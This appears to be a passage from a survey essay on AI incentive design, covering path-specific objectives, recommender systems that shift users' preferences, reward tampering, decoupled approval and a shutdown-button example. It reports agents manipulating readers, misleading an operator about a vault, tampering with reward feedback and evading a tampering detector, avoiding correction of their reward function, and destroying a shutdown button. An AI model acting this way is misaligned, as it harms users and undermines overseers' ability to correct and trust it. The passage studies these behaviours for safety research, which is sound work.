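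Carey and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that the lack of an incentive on a variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions. For a recommender, the proxies for a reader's opinions might include the reader's vocabulary, friends and habits, all of which recommendations can change along with the opinions.

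### Worlds that almost never happen

In practice the missing combination would probably turn up occasionally, but among unusual players. If 10,000 players face the mace and ten keep their original ranking, the agent can estimate what such players pay only from those ten. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it is beautiful. If all ten are like the artist, the agent predicts 20 dollars and sends every newcomer against the mace. If the ten had put down their phones during the match and bought nothing, it would predict 0 dollars and send everyone against the longsword.

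The agent is planning for a world that hardly ever occurs, and Armstrong and Gorman expect its behaviour to become unpredictable, perhaps surprisingly sensible and perhaps completely crazy. To illustrate the sensible possibility, they cite an earlier post by Armstrong, *JFK was not assassinated*, which argues that an agent with an impossible belief may not differ much from one without it. The agent in the post gives zero probability to Kennedy ever having been killed, though it would have sent the Secret Service home if it had been in charge of his security in Dallas.

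Armstrong and Gorman offer a substitution that avoids both problems. Designers can have the agent assume that a random future event will turn out a particular way. Nothing the agent does now can affect the event, so the event shares no information with anything in the agent's present. This suits some safety mechanisms, but it doesn't help with a player's rankings or a reader's tastes, because the agent's actions do affect those.

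### The replies

Tom Everitt, one of the researchers behind the redesign, agreed in a comment on the post that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect even when it has no control incentive on it, especially when the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. He and his co-authors had therefore changed the term "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive", to separate influence as a means from influence as a side effect.

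Armstrong and Gorman answered that the danger is greater than that of a side effect, because when there is mutual information, the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt acknowledged that there might be "interesting subtleties lurking there".

The disagreement affects what counts as stable. A puzzle box withstands an agent that fumbles with it, but an agent using the knowledge model acts more like one that presses the right spots. If it is offered twenty weapons instead of two, it will pick the same opponent as the manipulative agent did, as long as knowledge tracks ranking. To be stable, players' rankings would have to withstand the choices a manipulator would make, even though the agent has no incentive to change them. That would leave a very narrow gap between stable and non-manipulable, and this gap is what makes removing the incentive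 worthwhile.

This is consistent with the theorem about paths, which concerns optimal policies in a correct diagram. The agent in the mace case relies on a model it may have learned wrongly, or on a variable the designers forgot to include in the diagram.

Another commenter, Koen Holtman, had been working on similar designs. His *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposed agents that learn a model of the world, alter it, find the best action in the altered model and carry out that action in the real world. He replied to the mace example by extending the substitution, so that the agent predicts payments from the player's original knowledge as well as the original ranking. The agent then loses its instrumental control incentive on both. With the invented prices, it would predict the same payment for either opponent.

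Other channels would remain. In Holtman's example, an opponent wins and steals the newcomer's possessions, so the newcomer has to buy replacements. The designers could find each such channel and treat it in the same way, but every substitution makes the agent worse at raising payments. Holtman noted that with enough substitutions, it would be simpler to pick opponents with a random number generator. He prefers to write that these methods "suppress" an incentive, since indirect incentives may remain through other paths.

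### Cats and pandas

Holtman was nevertheless more optimistic than Armstrong and Gorman, and gave an example in which the redesign does help. A recommender lines up five posts, each ending with a link to the next. The reader either clicks the link or leaves the site. The reader has a 50 per cent chance of clicking if the next post is about cats, and a 40 per cent chance if it is about pandas. But a reader who clicks a panda link becomes fond of pandas and will click every later one. The recommender's model includes all of this.

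If the reader reaches each of the five posts by clicking a link, five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.063 + 0.031 clicks on average, or about 0.97. Five panda posts get an average of 2 clicks, 0.4 for each link, because a reader who clicks the first link also clicks the rest. No mixture of cats and pandas gets more, so the original agent shows pandas.

The redesigned agent predicts clicks from the reader's original opinions, under which every panda link has a 40 per cent chance.

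| Sequence | Average clicks in reality | Average clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

So the agent shows cats. The site gets about half the clicks it could have had, and the reader's opinion of pandas doesn't change. Holtman calls this a kind of myopia, because the agent under-invests in changing the reader's opinions.

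The benefit depends on the pandas being unattractive at first. If the first panda link had a 55 per cent chance of a click, the redesigned agent would show pandas too, just as the redesigned recommender showed the political posts that hardened its user's opinions. Holtman's limiting case is a site where every available post changes people's opinions, so the recommender will change them whichever post it chooses.

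The panda example also avoids the mutual-information problem, because of the order of events. Readers decide whether to click their first panda link before any panda post has had an effect, so the data include many readers who saw a panda link and still had their original opinions. In the game, however, the match changes the ranking before the player buys anything, so even a player who plays only once cannot supply the missing combination.

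Clean data for the recommender is still hard to collect. Holtman thinks that training the click model on users who each saw a single post would work, but it leaves so little data that recommendations may become much worse, measured by either engagement or user satisfaction. Carey and colleagues mention the alternative of assuming that posts do not affect one another, which Holtman rejects as false in practice. Real platforms make up for the missing data by grouping users with similar interests and pooling their clicks, which makes it harder to tell what users originally liked from what the platform has led them to like.

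### Deception as a side effect

An agent can also leave a person with false beliefs without having anything to gain from them. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) adapts an example by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An AI system can see whether a diamond is in a vault, but a human operator can't. The system can report the diamond's location in coordinates so precise that the operator can't understand them, or it can state plainly whether the diamond is there. It gets a reward of 1 for the precise report and 0 for the plain one. The operator gets a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether the diamond is there.

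The system always gives the coordinates. The operator cannot tell from them whether the diamond is there, and since it is equally likely to be there or not, the operator is right half the time. With the plain report, the operator could be right every time. No path leads from the operator's judgement to the system's reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on that judgement.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli still count this as an incentive to deceive, because they use "incentive" more widely. They say an agent has an incentive to influence a variable if the variable would have been different had the agent not played its best policy. Deception also requires that the influence disappear if the other party can see the truth directly, and that the other party act differently from how they would if they saw it. The operator's case meets both conditions, because an operator who could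 look into the vault would always judge correctly, whatever the system reported.

It is debatable whether "deception" is the right word, since the coordinates are accurate. Many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli suggest calling it intentional if the influence comes from a control incentive and unintentional if the influence is a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for intention. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would not light the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend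 to destroy the car.

The system with the vault passes the test, because the plain report would still earn it nothing even if the operator were certain to stay confused. The agent that uses the knowledge model to sell maces also passes. If newcomers were guaranteed to overrate the mace whichever opponent they faced, it would still predict 20 dollars for one opponent and 5 for the other. The original manipulative agent, if it uses the ranking model, fails, because the same guarantee would make the longsword opponent just as profitable. The two mace-selling agents send the same newcomers against the same opponents, but by this test only the one using the ranking model intends newcomers to overrate the mace.

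Deception can also come from random choice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and will not admit it, though nothing in the system selects that result for its effect on anyone's beliefs. Shkolnikov then tested two families of openly available language models in guessing games and simulated stock trading. Some deceptive-looking behaviour appeared without the mechanism that other researchers had proposed for it. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew affected how strongly the model favoured a deceptive answer.

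## Path-specific objectives and the condition they depend on, 2022

The redesigns debated in 2021 each dealt with one product, a recommender or a mobile game. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a training goal for any environment with a delicate part, including those where the agent acts many times and its early actions affect its later options. Their method changes only the calculation the agent learns from, not the environment. In that calculation, an action can change everything except the delicate state, which changes as it would have under some default action.

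### Cutting the paths

At each step the agent sees the robust state *S* and the delicate state *Z*, chooses an action and receives a reward. In the full diagram, the action can affect the next delicate state in two ways. For example, an article may change a reader's tastes directly, or it may make the reader more loyal to the platform, so that they come back more often, see more articles and develop new tastes.

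Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the arrows from actions to the delicate state and from the robust state to the delicate state, starting at the current step. They keep the other arrows, so the delicate state still changes over time and still affects the reward. A recommender still has to take a reader's tastes into account to get clicks, but it gets no reward for changing them.

The objective uses an idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001, the path-specific effect, which measures how much one thing affects another along some causal routes and not others. Medical researchers use it to separate the ways in which a treatment works. Let *a* be the action under consideration, *ā* the default action and π the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. *Z*(*ā*) is the course the delicate state would take if the agent chose *ā* now, and *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) is the total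 reward if the agent chose *a* while the delicate state kept to that course. Then

Objective(*a*) = *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) − *U*(*ā*, *Z*(*ā*))

The second term, the reward from the default action, is the same for every *a*, so the agent can ignore it and maximise the average of the first term. The policy π determines the agent's later decisions, which leaves a single decision to analyse, as the definition of an instrumental control incentive requires.

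Proposition 1 of the paper gives this formula and proves that the cut diagram allows no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. No path leads from the action to *Z*, so the theorem in *Agent Incentives* rules the incentive out. The real environment still has all its arrows, but incentives depend on the model in which the agent's policy is optimal, which here is the cut one. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues later proved that intention obeys the same path criterion, so the agent does not intend to change the delicate state either. Farquhar and colleagues add that the agent may still change that state systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else.

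The choice of default can decide what the agent does. In the earlier example with invented numbers, political posts got 60 clicks from a user whose opinions they had hardened, and would have got 40 if the user's opinions had been mild. Apolitical posts got 45. If the default is apolitical posts, the recommender compares 40 with 45 and shows apolitical posts. If the default is political posts, and a user with hardened opinions clicks on only 30 apolitical ones, the recommender compares 60 with 30 and shows political posts. It has no incentive to influence opinions in either case, but in the second it caters to hardened opinions that its own posts produce.

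### Choosing a default course

The redesign in *Agent Incentives* used the user's original opinions as a baseline, although it seemed not to need one. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to specify how the delicate state changes over time.

| Baseline | Course of the delicate state | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would happen under a default policy they trust | A good simulation of the whole system |
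| State baseline | A rule that gives the next value from the current state | Knowledge of how the delicate state usually changes |
| Fixed state | The value it has now, or had at the start | A record of that value, and reason to expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and regard the other two as heuristics. If designers instead use the agent's own policy and the real dynamics, they get the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, with all its incentives. The baseline must not depend on anything the current action affects, because that would restore the excluded path. It should also not depend on the policy being trained, because the standard convergence proofs would then no longer apply.

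Unlike an impact penalty, a path-specific objective uses the baseline only to fill in a value when computing the reward. The agent loses no reward if a reader's actual tastes move away from the baseline, so it has no incentive to keep them from changing.

### What experiments cannot reveal

Designers need values for *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)), but they can generally get them by experimenting on users only for effects over a single step. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if some variable responds to the action and then affects the outcome both by a path included in the effect and by a path excluded from it. Over several steps, the robust state after one step is such a variable.

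In an example with invented numbers, an excellent article makes half of all readers loyal, and so does the default article. Loyal readers develop a taste for crime stories and the others don't. A month later, readers who are loyal and like crime stories click ten times, and everyone else doesn't click at all. The path-specific objective scores the excellent article by combining the loyalty it produces with the tastes the default would have produced.

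If the two articles win over the same readers, half of all readers have both the loyalty and the taste, and the average is 5 clicks. If they win over opposite halves, nobody has both and the average is 0. If the two effects are independent, a quarter have both and the average is 2.5. An experiment can show that each article wins over half its readers, but not which of the three averages is right, because nobody can start the same month with both articles.

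Designers can assume independence, which gives 2.5. Under milder assumptions, they can sometimes find lower and upper limits, here 0 and 5. In a simulator, they can replay the same reader with the same chance events and change only the article, which is why the researchers computed their objectives in simulation.

A poor estimate does not restore the incentive, because each of the three baselines keeps the delicate state off the path from the action. But a poor estimate can still lead to bad choices. The mace-selling agent had no path through the player's ranking either, yet it chose the same opponents as a manipulative agent.

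Applying the method also requires someone to draw the diagram, and in real settings it's often unclear how to divide the world into variables. Someone must observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard when it consists of beliefs. If the agent can't see all of it, designers who can may still be able to compute the objective. Designers must also decide what counts as delicate, an ethical question that the method doesn't settle.

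### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose task is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route is slow, so the ice cream melts and the agent gets a small reward. On the short route, a person is standing beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
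|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges the person into the river, takes the short route and scores 10. In a case this simple, the designers could penalise barging. With a penalty of 11, the standard agent's behaviour would score −1. Farquhar and colleagues use this corrected score to evaluate behaviour, but do not give it to the agent.

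The path-specific agent uses a fixed-state baseline, so it evaluates its first move as if the person stays on the path whatever it does. By that calculation, the short way earns nothing even after barging, so the agent takes the long way and scores 1 on both the ordinary and the corrected measure.

However, barging first and then taking the long way also earns 1 in the same calculation, so the payoffs alone give the agent no reason to avoid barging. The agent loses only time by barging, so any small penalty for delay, such as the usual discounting of later rewards, is enough to make it leave at once, but nothing in the objective itself protects the person.

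If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent treats the current position as the new fixed state and takes the short way. To demonstrate this, the researchers gave the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes barged by accident and then deliberately took the short way. It averaged 1.43 on the ordinary reward and 0.9 on the corrected one.

The paper does not report how often the person fell in, but the averages imply that the agent pushed them in about 5 per cent of runs. The two scores differ by 0.53, and each push subtracts 11 from the corrected measure (0.53 / 11 ≈ 0.048). The rise in ordinary reward gives about the same answer, because a push usually turns a reward of 1 into 10, and 0.43 / 9 is also about 0.048. The agent had no incentive to cause this harm, but the person's position is unstable, so an occasional misstep by the agent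 can push them in.

Farquhar and colleagues defend the agent's opportunism after an accident because the person is already in the river. An agent that barged equally often but always took the long way would score only about 0.47 on the corrected measure. This is a reasonable way to score the agent, although the payoffs include no option to help the person out of the river.

### Holding a reward function or a reader still

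Farquhar and colleagues then reinterpreted several earlier safety proposals as path-specific objectives, each protecting a particular delicate state with a particular baseline. One is Krueger and colleagues' context swapping, which keeps moving recommenders between groups of users. The proposals make agents safe only if the protected state is also stable.

Many of them deal with reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a gridworld with rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially favours rocks. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects the function. Two other tiles switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds, respectively, between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both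 rewards to +1 and collects everything.

Current-reward-function optimisation, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that rewrite their own code, evaluates all future states by the reward function in force now, so altering the function brings no extra reward. One version of the agent still has a reason to protect its function, because it foresees that a corrected function would direct its later actions. It avoids the user and gathers rocks. Another version plans as if its current function will direct all its later actions, so it is indifferent to changes. It walks over the user's tile, the user corrects its function, and it gathers diamonds.

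In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the reward function is the delicate state, and the baseline fixes it at its present value. The function must therefore be stable under whatever the agent does to collect rocks or diamonds. On this board, the indifferent agent's route happens to cross the user's tile. If the route crossed a tile that flipped the reward for diamonds, the agent would have no reason to avoid it, and the altered function would then be the current one. Everitt and colleagues write that the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

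The recommender that is rewarded for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions also uses a fixed state. Farquhar and colleagues call it the frozen preference model. Its delicate state is the user's opinions, which have to remain stable under a stream of posts chosen to suit the user's original opinions. Some kinds of post may change them, as in the example where political posts were the most attractive and also hardened the user's views.

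### Learning a goal without steering it

Other methods let the agent learn its reward function from people while it acts. Such an agent may steer them towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

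They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on what the world is like, so that the agent's actions can reveal the function but not change it. In symbols, for a reward function *R* and possible worlds μ,

P(*R* | history) = Σ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | history)

with the sum running over the possible worlds. If the parents always agree, the child's process has this property, because asking either one reveals which world the child is in. Now suppose that the parents answer independently, each equally likely to say either career. The child can no longer expect to tilt the result by choosing a parent. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process unriggable. But consider the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". To match what the child learns from the mother, that world would have to make banking certainly right, and to match what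 the child learns from the father, it would have to make medicine certainly right. So the process is still influenceable.

This gap allows manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and normally the agent earns a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals. The chance of learning each goal is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

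Armstrong and colleagues make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. The child could adopt whatever answer the mother would have given, no matter whom the child then asks. Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to the rocks and diamonds example, with a safe policy under which the agent goes to the user and stays there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the reward function, so it gathers diamonds. Both methods use a policy baseline, and the delicate state is the reward function, including the process by which people shape it.

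An accident does less damage here than under current-reward-function optimisation, because the agent keeps pursuing the reward function from the hypothetical course of events even if it breaks the real reward function. But it can learn how the user's corrections work, as it must, only if they work the same way in the real and hypothetical courses. If its ordinary actions confuse the user or damage the channel that carries the corrections, its predictions may be wrong. And if the designers care about the user's own judgement, correctly predicting what the user would have wanted does not undo a change in what the user now wants.

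The agent may also have an incentive to gather more information about the hypothetical function. Everitt and colleagues warn that some ways of gathering it are undesirable, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced decoupled approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other. It learns only from that rating, which covers the action's long-term consequences, so the agent does not need to plan ahead.

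Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, and that tampering adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. An ordinary learner asks about the action it has just taken, so it receives a rating of 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper. A decoupled learner asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. While it still takes each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the ratings of both actions. The ratings become 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so it learns to work.

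The argument assumes that tampering raises all ratings by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues regard as too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails, for example, if an action raises the rating only when the agent asks about that same action. The baseline here is the agent's own changing policy, so they had to analyse the training themselves. For the version based on Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, they proved that the agent converges on the actions the supervisor prefers. The proof needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without that correction, the agent can converge on tampering.

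The experimenters tested the method in a 3D simulation where an agent collects apples. The feedback is the physical distance between two blocks, which the agent can knock or carry. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
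| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Trained on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had no incentive to disturb the blocks, because its rewards did not come from them, but it still did so in 6 per cent of episodes. That rate measures unmotivated influence. The blocks mostly withstood an agent that was only collecting apples, and the policy-gradient version of decoupled approval did no worse. When the experimenters gave the agent with true rewards an extra penalty from a tampering detector, its rate fell to 2 per cent. The detector could not substitute for removing the incentive, however, because a standard agent with the same penalty learned to evade it and tampered in 84 per cent of episodes.

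In this method, the delicate state is the mechanism that produces the feedback. It has to be stable under both the actions the supervisor approves of and the agent's random exploration. The supervisor in the experiment paid no attention to tampering, so Uesato and colleagues say their agents can be expected not to try to corrupt the feedback, but cannot be expected to avoid corrupting it.

### Ignoring one channel

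The most general of the earlier methods is meant to work for any channel the designers can define. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised a suggestion by the AI researcher Chris Olah. The agent chooses an action *A* to maximise the value of an outcome *C*, but ignores any effect that passes through *B*, which could be the source code of the program that computes its reward. To score a candidate action, the calculation draws a second action from the agent's own policy and uses it to determine *B*. A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher when *B* is determined in this way.

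In Taylor's example, *B* is whether someone presses a shutdown button.

| Action | What happens to the button | Value if pressed | Value if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Not pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button and shut down | Pressed | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and gets 9. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the agent always makes ten paperclips, the button is always pressed, and an agent that takes the press as given does better by shutting down. The agent therefore shuts down at once half the time and makes ten paperclips the other half. With a 50 per cent chance of a press, shutting down and making paperclips each score 5, pressing the button scores 2.5 and destroying it scores 4.5.

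So the agent doesn't try to influence the button, but its choice still determines whether the button is pressed. The agent's actual value is always 0, because the button is never pressed when the agent shuts down and always pressed when it makes paperclips. A comment under Taylor's post raises a further problem. Suppose a visible coin toss determines whether the button will be pressed, and the agent should make a paperclip if it will be and a staple if it won't. The agent ignores the coin because its score uses a separate draw of the button's state, so if paperclips score higher than staples, it always makes paperclips.

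Farquhar and colleagues extended this rule to many time steps and let the designers choose the default. Their fixed-state agent can respond when the delicate state changes, as it did when the person fell into the river. Under Taylor's rule, the part that must be stable depends on the channel. For the reward program, the code must withstand whatever the agent does to earn reward while treating the code as fixed.

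### An unacknowledged condition

Farquhar and colleagues describe the need for stability as a previously unacknowledged limitation of these methods. Some earlier papers had come close to acknowledging it. *Agent Incentives* stated that its definition ignores side effects, and Everitt and colleagues left side effects to future work, but these remarks only described what the analysis did not cover. Farquhar and colleagues went further and said that anyone who uses such a method to make an agent safe must also show that the protected part of the world can withstand the agent's ordinary behaviour.

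This is a gap in the case for safety, but it does not show that any of the methods causes harm. Farquhar and colleagues did not test each method for damage, and the experiment with the blocks is fairly reassuring about one of them. They also could not offer a general way to close the gap, because whether something is stable depends on which behaviours count as natural.

Besides political beliefs, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward. The assumption is easier to defend for isolated systems. A recommender that only seeks clicks is unlikely to affect a program on a separate, locked computer, but every article it shows can change the reader's tastes.

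## Showing that a system is unstable

A single example can show that a part of the world is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues describe the method as demonstrating a natural behaviour that produces bad outcomes. An investigator runs a system that acts without any motive to influence the delicate state and shows that the state ends up worse. Most attempts so far concern recommender systems, where the delicate state is people's tastes or opinions.

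### Behaviours without a motive

Random choice is the easiest behaviour to defend as natural, because a recommender that picks articles at random has no goal. Accurate prediction is closer to what companies deploy. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over a year has an incentive to change users' tastes, so if it changed them, the experiment would show only that tastes can be manipulated.

A causal influence diagram can show whether an objective gives an agent a motive, but the training process can create one too. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point in the current round and gains it a full point in the next. They rewarded only the current round, so a learner that behaved as intended would defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. They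 then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With the same reward, agents in large populations often cooperated. Agents that had cooperated earlier tended to be doing well when the copying happened, so they were more likely to be copied.

Q-learning agents also ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without any copying. An agent that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the round before, so it mostly tries cooperating in good rounds and overestimates the value of doing so. The agents always defected unless the experimenters started them from a favourable position. Still, a system with a short-sighted reward can act as if it were investing in the future, so anyone who claims its effects are unmotivated has to rule this out.

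### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service, which Farquhar and colleagues reused. It has 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. At each step the simulator draws some readers, choosing loyal types more often. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses an article for each reader. Readers who get good recommendations become more loyal, and all readers become more interested in the type of article they were shown, whether or not they clicked.

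Krueger and colleagues modelled this last rule on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more readily once they have met it before. In the simulator, a reader's interests form a list of numbers, *W*, whose squares add up to 1. When the recommender shows topic *j*, the simulator makes two changes:

*W*ⱼ → *W*ⱼ + 0.003

every *W* → *W* / √(Σ *W*²)

The second line rescales the list, so a growing interest in one topic shrinks the interest in all the others.

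Suppose there are only two topics, and a reader starts with an interest of 0.80 in crime and 0.60 in gardening (invented numbers). In Farquhar and colleagues' version, these are also the chances that the reader clicks. An accurate recommender shows crime every time. The table compares 500 steps of this with 500 steps of alternating between the topics, which approximates random choice. The last column gives the cosine distance from the starting interests, which both groups of researchers used to measure drift. It is 0 when the mix of interests has not changed.

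| Recommendations | Interest in crime | Interest in gardening | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Crime 500 times | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Crime and gardening in turn | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.004 |

The accurate recommender nearly wipes out the reader's interest in gardening. Its articles now get clicks 99 per cent of the time, but it would have shown crime at every step even without this gain. Alternating the topics also changes the reader, by evening out the two interests, but the change is about thirty times smaller.

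### Slowing the drift

The full experiment ran 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the readers, for 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, population-based training replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Each recommender by itself learned only to predict the present click, but the copying favoured recommenders whose readers had already become easy to predict, and so introduced an incentive to change readers.

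Krueger and colleagues compared 20 runs with copying and 20 without. With copying, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Copying increased the drift only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, recommenders trained with copying showed less drift than those trained without it. The experimenters emphasise that drift happens in this simulator "by construction" and that they were testing whether copying could increase it.

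Farquhar and colleagues tested how much drift would remain without the incentive. They replaced the score that decides which recommenders to copy with a path-specific objective, which ignores clicks gained by changing readers' preferences. They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds and tried three baselines: readers' initial preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and a rule that slightly increases each reader's preference for their favourite topic at every step.

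All three baselines slowed the drift by similar amounts, and the one with random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, and the extra computation added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Readers' loyalty, which the researchers had chosen not to protect, changed at about the same rate as before.

But the drift continued under all three baselines. Some drift occurred even with random recommendations, which involve no learning, incentive or information about the reader. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that this environment is not stable. Preferences drift faster when readers see the same topic more often, and accurate prediction makes them see the same topic more often.

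### Why context swapping backfired

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different way to remove the incentive. In context swapping, the recommenders rotate through the copies of the reader population, so each serves a given population for only one step at a time. If a recommender makes its readers easier to predict, the next recommender gets the benefit, so the first is no longer more likely to be copied.

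In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation down to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exceptions were small populations with frequent copying, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the news service, the method had no significant effect on drift when Krueger and colleagues combined it with copying. They think it does not suit that environment, because the populations grow apart and the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

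Context swapping was meant to weaken the incentive, and in Farquhar and colleagues' runs it slowed the drift at first. A recommender that faces a new population at every step learns slowly, and a poor predictor spreads its recommendations over many topics. Later, the variety of readers acted as a regulariser, keeping the recommenders from fitting the quirks of any one population. The recommenders became more accurate and showed their readers the same topics more often, so the drift ended up larger than it was without swapping.

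Farquhar and colleagues identify two flaws in the method. Each recommender returns to the same readers after a full rotation, so the method weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The populations also diverge from the start, whereas a path-specific objective restarts its comparison from the current situation at each decision.

### Users who adapt to what is on offer

A sceptic could object that drift was bound to appear in a simulator whose readers always grow fonder of what they see. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used a different account of how people change, adapted from economics. Its simulated users move towards convenient tastes, meaning those that the recommendations they expect would satisfy, but also weigh how well those recommendations suit their present tastes.

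Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Around 80 and 270 degrees, users choose less randomly, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers trained a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement at the current step, and a long-horizon one, which planned ahead and so had an incentive to move users' tastes to where it could get more engagement. They also trained a long-horizon recommender with a penalty for shifting tastes. They scored the items users chose in three ways and averaged each score over 1,000 simulated sequences of recommendations.

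| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes they would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender is an example of manipulation. Its users were highly engaged with items that, on balance, they would have slightly disliked under their initial tastes. The short-sighted recommender is the better test of stability, because its objective did not include later engagement. It pushed users' tastes in the same direction, though much less strongly. Under their initial tastes, users would have valued the items they chose only about a third as much as they did.

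This independently supports Farquhar and colleagues' finding, because the users follow a different rule. However, Carroll and colleagues designed the setting so that a planning recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they allowed each recommender only six ways of composing its lists. They warn that real users probably change in more complicated ways.

Their method could nevertheless make demonstrations on real platforms safer. They trained a model on 7,500 recorded sequences of recommendations and choices, with no information about how tastes changed, and used it to predict what a new recommender would do to users. For the sum of the three scores in the table, the model predicted 8.91 for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, against a true total of 6.33, and 14.87 for the penalised one, against a true 16.05. It overrated the manipulative recommender but still ranked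 the two correctly. With a good enough model, a company could look for instability before exposing anyone to a new system. However, the recorded choices here came from simulated users, and the method requires designers to specify how people choose among items given their tastes.

### What the simulator builds in

Simulations based on real records share some of these problems. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They simulated two further years with eight kinds of recommender, retraining each one monthly on the choices it had helped to produce. They also varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always.

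At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm. But each user's consumption became less varied over time, even when they never followed recommendations, so at least part of the narrowing must come from the simulated users themselves. When they choose for themselves, 40 per cent of the items they consider are their own past favourites and another 40 per cent are generally popular, so their habits reinforce themselves.

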